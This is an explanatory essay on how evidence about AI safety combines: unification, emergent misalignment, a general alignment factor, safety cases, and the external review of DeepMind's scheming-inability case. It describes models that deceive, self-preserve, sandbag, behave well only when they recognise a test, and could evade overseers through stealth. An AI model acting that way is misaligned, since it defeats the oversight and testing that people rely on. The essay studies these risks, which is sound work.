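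Morrison (2000) objects that unifying and explaining often have little to do with each other. One of her examples is James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which unified electricity, magnetism and light without establishing what mechanism carried electromagnetic waves. The objection matters for safety because a theory might summarise many test results without identifying what produces them, leaving a developer with little idea of when a model's good behaviour will stop.

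### How unification adds support

Unification might still be evidence, even when it explains nothing. Myrvold argues this in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, using the case of Copernicus. Mars takes 1.88 years to travel once around the zodiac, and every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. In a basic Earth-centred system, these two figures come from separate circular motions, so either could have been different without changing the other. If the planets orbit the Sun, Mars seems to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it, and the first figure fixes the second: 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14. The figures favour Copernicus only when taken together, because on his theory one can be calculated from the other.

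Myrvold measures how much two facts reveal about each other by their mutual information:

I(e₁, e₂) = log [ Pr(e₁ and e₂) / (Pr(e₁) × Pr(e₂)) ]

This is zero if the facts are independent, and positive if learning one makes the other more probable. I(e₁, e₂ | h) is the same quantity, calculated on the assumption that a hypothesis h is true. If the support that evidence gives to h is the logarithm of h's new probability divided by its old one, Bayes' theorem implies:

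support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + I(e₁, e₂ | h) − I(e₁, e₂)

Suppose the hospital gives its chatbot two tests. In one, the chatbot should admit that it doesn't know whether two drugs interact. In the other, it should refuse when a user presses it to falsify the record of a controlled drug. Let h be the hypothesis that a single trait, honesty, governs both behaviours. The alternative is that training shaped them separately. If h is true, the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. An honest chatbot passes each test 90 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 10 per cent, so the overall chance of passing each test is 50 per cent. Suppose the chance is also 50 per cent under the alternative.

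A pass on one test alone does not favour h. The chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41 if h is true and 0.25 if it is false. If the hospital initially gave h a probability of 50 per cent, the overall chance of two passes was 0.33, so two passes raise the probability of h to 0.5 × 0.41/0.33, or 62 per cent. In the formula, each pass separately gives h zero support. The mutual information, using logarithms to base 2, is log(0.41/0.25) = 0.71 given h and log(0.33/0.25) = 0.40 without assuming h. All the support for h comes from the difference, 0.31.

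However, two failures would have supported h just as strongly, because a dishonest chatbot is as likely to fail both tests as an honest one is to pass both. Unification here supports the claim that one trait explains both results, but not the claim that the trait is a good one. The evidence for the second claim is that the chatbot passed both tests, which makes it 99 per cent probable that the chatbot is honest if h is true.

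### Does the theory also have to explain?

Marc Lange objected to this account in 2004. He thought a theory should get extra credit only for tracing different facts to a common origin. As Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid recount in *Unification and Surprise*, he argued that Myrvold's measure can give credit for merely joining two unrelated theories together. Jonah Schupbach and Myrvold replied that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, which is that only an explanation can earn such credit.

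Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, illustrates his reply with two identical lists of ten coin tosses. One explanation is that someone tossed one fair coin and reported the results twice. Another is that someone tossed two fair coins and the results happened to match. Only the first gives the lists a common origin, but both guarantee a match, so the evidence raises the probability of both by a factor of 1,024 relative to the plain hypothesis that there were two coins. Two lists of ten tosses match by chance only once in 1,024 times, so the coincidence explanation started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the evidence only makes the two equally probable. People are right to dismiss the coincidence, but only because it was improbable to begin with.

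Lange also pointed out that facts can have a common origin without being informative about each other once that origin is known. In Blanchard's version of his example, a patient called Jones has a rash and an inflamed lining of the lungs. Lupus could have caused both, or flu could have caused the inflammation and a rare genetic disorder the rash. If a doctor assumes either explanation, the rash gives no further information about the inflammation, so the mutual information given the hypothesis is zero in both cases.

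Myrvold answers that the doctor should ask how common the diseases are. Suppose lupus affects 1 person in 2,000 and the symptoms are equally likely under either explanation. If the other two diseases are independent and also affect 1 person in 2,000 each, only 1 person in 4 million has both, so lupus is far more probable. If the symptoms instead fitted two independent diseases that each affected 1 person in 20, 1 in 400 would have both, and the two-disease explanation would be five times as probable as lupus. Blanchard agrees that the difference lies in the prior probabilities but thinks explanatory unification helps to set them. Myrvold doubts that any general rule of this kind holds.

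Castellani and colleagues think that finding a unified theory can itself be evidence for it, if scientists had good reason to expect that none existed. A conspiracy theory also traces many events to a common origin, but such theories are so easy to invent that finding one is no surprise. We should also ask how easy it is to invent theories about AI models, which often describe a model's character in terms loose enough to fit most results.

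### A bad habit that spread

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, reported a result that seemed to need a unifying theory. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes without warning the user. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. Afterwards the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were about 6 per cent of its answers to a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

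The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it mattered.

According to the persona account, a network first learns to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in human writing, and later training gets it to play a helpful assistant. A malicious character would secretly sabotage someone's code, so on this account, training on such examples makes the network more likely to play a malicious character everywhere. This gives a single explanation for the code, the political remarks and the bad advice, and it also fits the harmless classroom version. But researchers already knew those results when they developed the account in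 detail, so later experiments are a better test.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran such experiments for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature became more active after harmful training. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one, as the persona account predicts. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also largely restored a misaligned model, which makes more sense if the harmful training had changed one general tendency than if it had taught thousands of separate bad answers.

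In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether misbehaviour in different models had the same internal cause. They found a pattern of activity associated with misbehaviour in one model and removed it from other models trained on different harmful data. Those models misbehaved less too. This is fairly strong evidence of a common cause, at least within one family of models.

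The persona account predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It does not explain why 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned instead of 2 or 80, and the same training affected some other models much less. The experiments also do not show that a network has anything like a character. Perhaps training strengthens harmful answers in general more easily than harmful answers confined to code. That theory would also unify the results, and would predict the effects of many of the same interventions.

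### When good conduct goes with good conduct

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) looked for a common pattern across models instead of inside one. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, deception and protecting privacy. In many scenarios, behaving well had a drawback. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to drop its accurate criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

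Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. Between pairs of behaviours, 95.3 per cent of correlations were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination captured 60.2 per cent of the variation, and the next best captured 7.8 per cent. They call the first a general alignment factor and compare it to *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from people's intelligence test scores.

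The factor explains much more of the variation in some behaviours than in others. A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of variation explained. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963, so the factor explains 93 per cent of its variation. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, had a loading of 0.232 (5 per cent), partly because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. Self-preservation, one of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, had a loading of −0.113 (about 1 per cent), so a model's general score is almost no help in predicting it.

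Petrova and Burden take the minus sign to mean that models with higher general scores preserve themselves less. But 5 is the best conduct on the scale they describe, so unless they reversed it for self-preservation, the sign would mean that models that behaved better in other areas did slightly worse on self-preservation. The figure is too close to zero to support either interpretation.

The factor unifies in Myrvold's sense, because it reflects how informative one result is about another. At a correlation of 0.54, one behaviour accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in a second. But a statistical factor is only a pattern that a theory should explain. Petrova and Burden accept that it could reflect a real common trait, or could arise because developers apply similar training to all the behaviours. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have good brakes and good airbags, but fitting better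 brakes to a cheap car won't improve its airbags. Psychologists have had the same dispute about human intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate in this way without any general ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

The scoring method could also have strengthened the pattern. If the judge gave a model higher scores because of its general style, all of that model's scores would have risen together. Petrova and Burden checked 50 scenarios against human raters and found a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's scores and the human average. But the judge and the raters rarely agreed about which faults a response had (their agreement score was 0.11, where 1 is perfect). The judge's overall scores therefore seem sound, but they may partly reflect a general impression.

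Capability is another possible cause. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, that score correlated at 0.72 with the alignment factor and so shared 52 per cent of its variation. A more capable model may better understand what a situation requires. It may also be better at working out what an evaluator wants to see, and these scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Petrova and Burden also caution that the factor needs replication with a larger sample, because they had fewer models than behaviours.

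### Judging explanations from inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an "explanatory virtues framework" for judging such explanations in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), using standards from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians ask how probable an explanation makes the evidence. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The physicist David Deutsch asks whether an explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts. Philosophers in the nomological tradition look for general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi urge researchers to look for unifying explanations and for principles that hold across networks.

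By these standards, the toxic persona feature is a better explanation than the persona story alone. The story is easy to vary, because if a model misbehaved only when it wrote code, defenders of the story could say that the model was playing a careless programmer. Naming a particular internal feature is riskier, because broad misbehaviour without that feature would count against the explanation. The feature also has wide scope and has been fruitful, since it led to experiments that nobody could have designed from behaviour alone.

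The explanation does less well on simplicity and laws. Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder learns, and choosing a different number may split one feature into several, so it is unclear how many things the explanation involves. There is also no law for calculating how much misbehaviour a given change in the feature will cause. Nguyen observes that successes in AI research typically come from exploration, not from confirming a prediction made beforehand.

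Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "compact proofs" a promising method. Researchers use an explanation of a network's parts to prove a minimum for its accuracy across all possible inputs. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher minimum, so researchers can measure how good the explanation is. The hospital would most like to have a proof that covers every input. But the early demonstrations used tiny networks that pick the largest of a few numbers, and "dangerous drug advice" has no mathematical definition that a proof could use.

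### Two theories that unify the same record

Suppose the chatbot passes every test the hospital gives it. The results still fit both earlier hypotheses, that the chatbot is aligned and that it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. We cannot use unification to choose between them, whether Myrvold or Lange is right about it, because under either hypothesis one pass is informative about the next and all the passes have a common origin.

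The coin example doesn't solve this problem. Myrvold could dismiss the chance match because it was improbable beforehand, but neither of these theories involves a coincidence, since ordinary training might produce either kind of model. The warning about conspiracy theories also applies to both, because people can fit either theory to a clean record so easily that the fit should surprise nobody.

Evidence from inside the model helps only if it is more likely under one theory than the other. Finding a "helpful character" feature at work during the tests would not help, because it is consistent with both theories. Researchers would have to find out whether the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. They could look for internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and run the tests again. An aligned model should behave as before, while a model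 that behaves well only because it recognises tests should start to misbehave.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported that suppressing such activity made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Such a result is hard to interpret by itself because interfering with a network can damage it in other ways. Researchers therefore also need to suppress unrelated activity and compare the effects.

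The method's value also depends on how often it catches models that behave well only under test. Suppose, with invented figures, that it catches 80 per cent of such models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of aligned ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. In the earlier example, ordinary testing could not bring the chance that a model was unsafe below 2.2 per cent, but this clean result would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent. However, the 80 per cent figure would have to come from models with planted faults, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

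### Reasoning about cases nobody tested

A well-supported theory would let the hospital draw conclusions about situations it has not tested. In the example with two tests, suppose honesty would affect a third behaviour in the same way, such as whether the chatbot reports its own earlier mistakes. If training shaped each behaviour separately, two passes leave the chance of good behaviour in the third case at 50 per cent. If honesty governs all three, the chance is 89 per cent. The hospital is 62 per cent confident in the honesty theory, so its overall estimate should be 74 per cent. Passed tests do not justify raising the estimate for an untested case unless there is some reason to think that the tested and untested cases have a common cause.

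The same theory makes bad results more worrying. Two failures would lower the estimate for the third behaviour to 26 per cent. If the hospital found that its vendor's model had secretly put security holes into the pharmacy's software, it would have reason, on the persona account, to distrust the model's drug advice, even if that advice had passed every test.

Such inferences are only as precise as the theory behind them. Astronomers can calculate numerical predictions from Newton's theory, but the persona account supports only predictions that some behaviour will become more or less likely. An 89 per cent chance of good behaviour in an untested case is also a much weaker claim than fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100,000. For now, these theories are probably more useful for deciding what to test than for supporting safety claims. If a model scores low on one behaviour closely tied to the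 general factor, that is a reason to check the others. Self-preservation needs separate tests whatever the model's general score.

Petrova and Burden suggest that the general score might predict behaviours that nobody has tested. Someone could check this by scoring a new model on 36 of the behaviours, writing down a forecast for the 37th, and only then running the scenarios that test it. The result would show that the general score adds something only if the forecast were more accurate than one based only on the model's capability and on how its developer's earlier models behaved.

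## Do several kinds of evidence add up when they are combined in a safety case?

The hospital might now have a clean test record, a forecast that came true, an auditor's report and evidence from inside the model. None of these alone comes close to establishing that the chatbot gives fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100,000. The hospital might still hope that they are enough together, since several witnesses can be more convincing than one.

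Engineers in dangerous industries combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and the builders of tall buildings have since adopted them, and several AI developers now mention them in their safety policies.

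### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims that are easier to support. The hospital could divide its claim into one that the chatbot endorses a dangerous combination in at most 1 of every 1,000 answers, and another that the automatic check against a drug database misses at most 1 in 100 of these errors. The evidence might be 2,995 clean answers for the first claim and 299 planted errors, all caught by the check, for the second. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the main claim. Here, it multiplies the two rates to get 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

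The hospital now needs about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, although its confidence is slightly lower because each test has a 5 per cent chance of misleading it. But this saving depends on an argument that needs its own support. Multiplying the rates assumes that the check will catch the chatbot's real errors as often as it caught the planted ones. Suppose the chatbot makes most of its errors when a pharmacist misspells a drug's name, and the database doesn't recognise misspelt names either. The check might then miss half of the errors, and pharmacists would see a dangerous answer once in 2,000. Such a possibility is called a defeater, a reason that would undermine the argument if it were true. The hospital could test for this one by planting errors that contain misspelt names.

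Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI often leave out the argument. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. They also object that AI developers tend to write the case after building the model. An aircraft engine is safe, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the case. A safety case written at the end can turn into "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

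### Two tests with the same flaw

Scientists usually trust a claim more when different kinds of evidence support it than when the same kind supports it repeatedly. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains. They relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in water and the blue of the sky, and they gave similar answers. Any one method might have contained a hidden mistake, but it was hard to believe that mistakes in all of them would lead to nearly the same number. Philosophers call this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. Engineers have a similar idea, which Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* compares to the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket.

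How much a second test adds depends heavily on whether its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose a safe chatbot always passes both tests, and an unsafe one passes each with probability 0.2. If the tests are independent, an unsafe chatbot passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is also the likelihood ratio for two passes. If the hospital initially put the chance that its chatbot was unsafe at 20 per cent, one pass would reduce this to 4.8 per cent and two passes to 1 per cent.

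Now suppose that most of the 0.2 comes from a flaw that both tests share. With probability 0.15, an unsafe chatbot has a kind of fault that neither test can detect, perhaps because the same incomplete list of dangerous combinations was behind both. Otherwise it passes each test independently with probability r. Each test still has to let an unsafe chatbot through 20 per cent of the time, so:

0.15 + 0.85r = 0.2, which gives r = 0.059

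P(passes both | unsafe) = 0.15 + 0.85r² = 0.153

Two passes now leave a 3.7 per cent chance that the chatbot is unsafe, so the second test adds very little evidence. Passing ten such tests would still leave a 3.6 per cent chance, because the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.15 however many are passed. Evaluation awareness sets the same kind of limit, and tests of very different subjects can share this flaw.

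A much weaker test without the flaw would be more useful. If an unsafe chatbot would pass it half the time, adding it to the two flawed tests halves the ratio to 0.076 and lowers the chance that the chatbot is unsafe to 1.9 per cent. This is a good reason to want evidence about how a developer built its model, as Feakins and colleagues do. Design decisions are weaker evidence about a neural network than about an engine. But if a developer kept all material about nerve agents out of the training data, that is some reason to expect the model to lack information about them, and the reason does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

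### When more evidence lowers confidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis has exceptions, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their simple model, an instrument always reports the truth if it works and reports at random if it is broken.

Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive report 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the reports if the claim is false divided by their probability if it is true, so a lower ratio means stronger evidence. Two positive reports from separate instruments have a ratio of (0.8 × 0.2)² / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)², or 0.20. Two from the same instrument have a ratio of (0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²), or 0.14, so they are stronger evidence. A broken instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4 per cent of the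 time, so the repetition is a good sign that this one works.

This exception probably matters little for clean safety test results, because a broken test usually finds nothing wrong. If a broken test passed 95 per cent of models, the ratio would be 0.78 for passing the same test twice and 0.63 for passing two separate tests, so variety would again be better.

Littlewood and Wright (2007) found a more surprising exception in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They imagined a computerised safety system whose probability of failing when needed must be below 1 in 1,000. One line of argument, or "leg", is that the system has passed thousands of tests without a failure. This relies on the test oracle judging each output correctly. The other leg is a mathematical proof that the software does what its written specification requires. This relies on the specification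 being right. People who misunderstand what the system should do may get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12 per cent chance that the claim is false, and the two together leave 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 per cent. In another example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the system is 0.02 per cent. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much.

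They then searched numerically for cases in which adding a second leg lowers confidence, and found one. In it, an assessor starts 80 per cent confident in the claim. The proof alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96 per cent. But the proof and the tests together give only 96.7 per cent, so an assessor who already has the test results becomes less confident after learning that the proof succeeded.

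In the example, the assessor thinks hardly any software is perfect, so a proof against a correct specification would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright also assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 0.03 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and the clean tests mean very little.

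Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in this example, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. But the reasoning is familiar from ordinary life. If the hospital's vendor reported a perfect score on an exam that good pharmacists usually fail, the hospital might suspect that the chatbot had seen the answers and then doubt the vendor's other results too.

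### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for their company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming when Google used it internally. Because this claim was about the model's abilities, they didn't have to show that its goals were good.

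The argument has two steps. The first is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth to do severe harm in secret. Situational awareness means knowing what it is and how people are using and overseeing it, and being able to use that knowledge. Stealth means acting without its overseers noticing, and the model would need to do this as well as the most skilled humans. The second step is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The evidence came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The model did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests, such as covering its tracks, and failed most of the awareness tests. It did better at steering people's decisions without their noticing.

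Tests of stealth and situational awareness appear at first to give a safety case the varied support it should have. If the stealth tests turned out to be misleading, the model's lack of situational awareness would still keep people safe, and vice versa.

But both sets of tests assume that the model was trying to do well. A model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same poor results on both. To choose when to underperform, it would need to recognise that it was being tested, which is a form of situational awareness. So if the model did have situational awareness, the evidence that it lacked stealth would become unreliable too. Phuong and colleagues listed deliberate underperformance among the weaknesses of their case, but did not rule it out.

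### What six outside reviewers found

Six people then reviewed this case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from its published documents. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counteract the tendency of people who write a safety case to look for evidence that supports it.

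Two of the reviewers examined the test results using confirmation theory, which makes the same comparison as a likelihood ratio. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They answered in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought that numerical likelihoods would be too subjective and that the evidence overlapped too much.

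They found "moderate" support for the claims that the model did not reliably show top-level stealth, or the relevant kind of awareness, on these tests. They found only "weak" support for the claims that mattered in deployment, which were that the model lacked these abilities in actual use. Software around the model could supply some of what it lacked. For example, a memory that lasts between sessions might let it gradually build an awareness of its situation that a single session would not reveal.

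The eleven awareness tests also overlapped. Nine of them depended on whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, and the reviewers thought there were about three different tests. Suppose that a model with situational awareness would fail any one test half the time. It would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 attempts if they were independent, but if there were only three independent tests, it would fail all of them once in eight attempts.

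The reviewers say that the exercise forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". This is understandable, since a manager can't use a rating of "weak" to decide whether to release a model, and nobody has a rule for combining one "weak" with another. But the discovery that nine tests were variations on one idea is useful, because the developer can then write different tests.

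The reviewers had more success with counterexamples to the argument's other step. Phuong and colleagues had argued that a harmful model would need exceptional stealth because humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two software failures that caused severe harm without any stealth. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a faulty update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

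These examples refute the premise as worded, but they were accidents, whereas a saboteur has intentions to hide. They still show that a single bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage, so a hostile model might only have to make one change that looked like an honest mistake. Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a better match because one of the bank's traders concealed positions that cost it almost 5 billion euros in 2008.

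Whether these examples count against the premise also depends on what "severe" means. The safety case did not define it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's losses fall below that threshold. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage probably did not do that. A more precise version of the premise might therefore be consistent with these examples, but someone would have to state and defend it.

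The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh for a research paper but appropriate if anyone is going to rely on the case. They also say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. One gap will get worse as developers improve their models. Google DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but developers are working hard to add the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because awareness of context and good planning make a product more useful.

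### Looking for defeaters first

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. This is a reason to discount some of their complaints slightly, such as that the case did not follow the rules of a notation Bloomfield helped to create. The complaints about shared assumptions and missing definitions do not depend on the notation.

In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check the argument's logic (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*). At each step, the smaller claims must be enough to establish the larger one. Any condition the step depends on gets its own "sideclaim", which also needs support. In the hospital's case, one sideclaim would be that the database catches real errors as often as planted ones.

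Next, the assessors search for defeaters. They must either defeat each one, by showing that it is false or harmless, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt that poses a negligible risk. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, one whose conclusion no credible new information would change. This standard is very high and may be out of reach for an AI model. One defeater is the possibility that the model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Nobody yet knows how to defeat this one completely, and for a dangerous model it would be hard to call the risk negligible.

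Bloomfield and Rushby complete these two stages before they put numbers on what is left. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case did not reach the numerical step, because too many defeaters remained.

### Should anyone put a number on it?

A safety case often ends with a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that developers often cannot make such claims without qualification. Developers can instead state how confident they are, but engineers disagree about whether to express that confidence as a number.

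Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of how both verbal and numerical estimates of risk can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

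Their own method treats confidence as an assessor's personal probability that a claim is true, and doubt as the remaining probability. The calculation depends on how the claims fit together. If independent lines of evidence address the same worry, the assessor multiplies the doubts. For example, if testing gives an assessor 95 per cent confidence in a claim and an automated inspection of the code gives 90 per cent, the doubts are 5 and 10 per cent. Their product is 0.5 per cent, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

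If several steps must all work, the assessor multiplies the confidences instead. A company that promises to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week must detect the problem, prepare a response and carry it out. If it has 90 per cent confidence in each step, it should have only 73 per cent confidence in the promise. Additional claims can therefore raise confidence when any one of them is enough, or lower it when all of them must hold.

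Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the combined confidence depends heavily on whether the lines of evidence are independent. If two lines each give 49 per cent confidence, multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 74 per cent, but the true figure could be anything from 49 to 98 per cent. They suggest calculating the result under different assumptions to see whether the difference matters. For the two tests with a shared flaw, the hospital would find that the chance of an unsafe chatbot is between 1 and 3.7 per cent, and could ask whether it would make the same decision at both ends of that range.

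Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, found that all 12 of the methods they examined for calculating confidence could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby recount several of their examples. In one, 19 claims have strong support and one has almost none. Averaging them gives high confidence, even if the weak claim is the one that matters. In another, an assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but the calculated confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

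The reply is that such arguments would never reach the numerical stage of Assurance 2.0, because assessors would already have rejected a claim with almost no support. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the confidence in the list of hazards, so in the second example their result would fall almost to zero. This answers the extreme cases, but it is less helpful when assessors are 70 per cent confident in a claim and must decide whether that is enough to call it true.

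Their own formulas can also mislead. In one of their examples, an assessor divides the risk among three sets of circumstances, with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the total, and is 90, 95 and 80 per cent confident that the system handles each. The weighted average, 90.5 per cent, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system copes with whichever set of circumstances arises. But confidence that the system handles all three cannot be higher than 80 per cent, the lowest of the three figures.

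The example with testing and code inspection has the opposite problem. If the assessor is only 90 per cent sure that the two methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent that testing gave alone, although an overlap between two methods is no reason to trust either of them less. The multiplication assigns zero confidence to the case where the methods overlap. Using 95 per cent for that case would give about 99 per cent overall.

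So Graydon and Holloway's warning still partly applies, even to a method designed with it in mind. The numbers are probably most useful for comparing parts of a case. If a small change in one assumption greatly changes the result, the assessors know where to look for more evidence, even if they don't believe the final figure.

### Whether the people who decide understand the case

A safety case can be logically sound and still do no good if the person who signs it hasn't understood it. In the past, writing a good one was a sign of understanding, because nobody could do it without learning a lot about the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this is no longer true, because companies are in a hurry and AI models can now write documents that look coherent whether or not any human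 understands them.

Their proposal, published in August, is to assess the understanding separately. The people responsible would first write down why they think the available understanding is sufficient, listing the simplifications in their argument and explaining why each is true enough for the decision. The hospital, for instance, treats the chatbot's errors and the database's omissions as independent. That is almost certainly false, but it might be close enough if tests with misspelt names go well.

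The decision-maker would then write a personal statement about the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, they would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They report that this led them to change the system and the safety case as well as the paperwork. They also wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet. The trial is therefore some evidence that people can apply the method, but it doesn't show whether people who pass the tests make better decisions.

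The hospital would have particular trouble with such a test. Its managers could learn to explain the database check and predict which errors it will miss. But to explain why the chatbot itself rarely makes a dangerous error, they would need a safety case for the underlying model that they could build into their own. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide such safety cases to customers.

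## What is lost when outsiders cannot replicate a safety result?

Much of the evidence in the hospital's safety case comes from the chatbot's vendor, and some comes from the company that trained the underlying model. A scientist who doubted such evidence would ask another laboratory to repeat the work. The hospital often can't do this because the developer doesn't release the model's weights.

### What replication is for

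A second laboratory can catch mistakes that the first could not easily notice. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The cause was a loose fibre-optic cable in their own timing equipment. A neighbouring experiment timed the same beam with separate equipment and found nothing unusual.

Repetition also shows which results were luck. In 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Ninety-seven of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only about a third of the repeats found one. Repetition also makes fraud harder to keep up. Other physicists failed to reproduce the electronic devices that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs described, and in 2002 some of them noticed identical random noise in his graphs of different experiments.

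A result that holds when other people test it elsewhere with different materials probably holds more widely too. AI evaluators have particular trouble showing that their results generalize. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who finds it "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings tested. Repeating a test with different questions, users and software might help, but repeating it exactly wouldn't.

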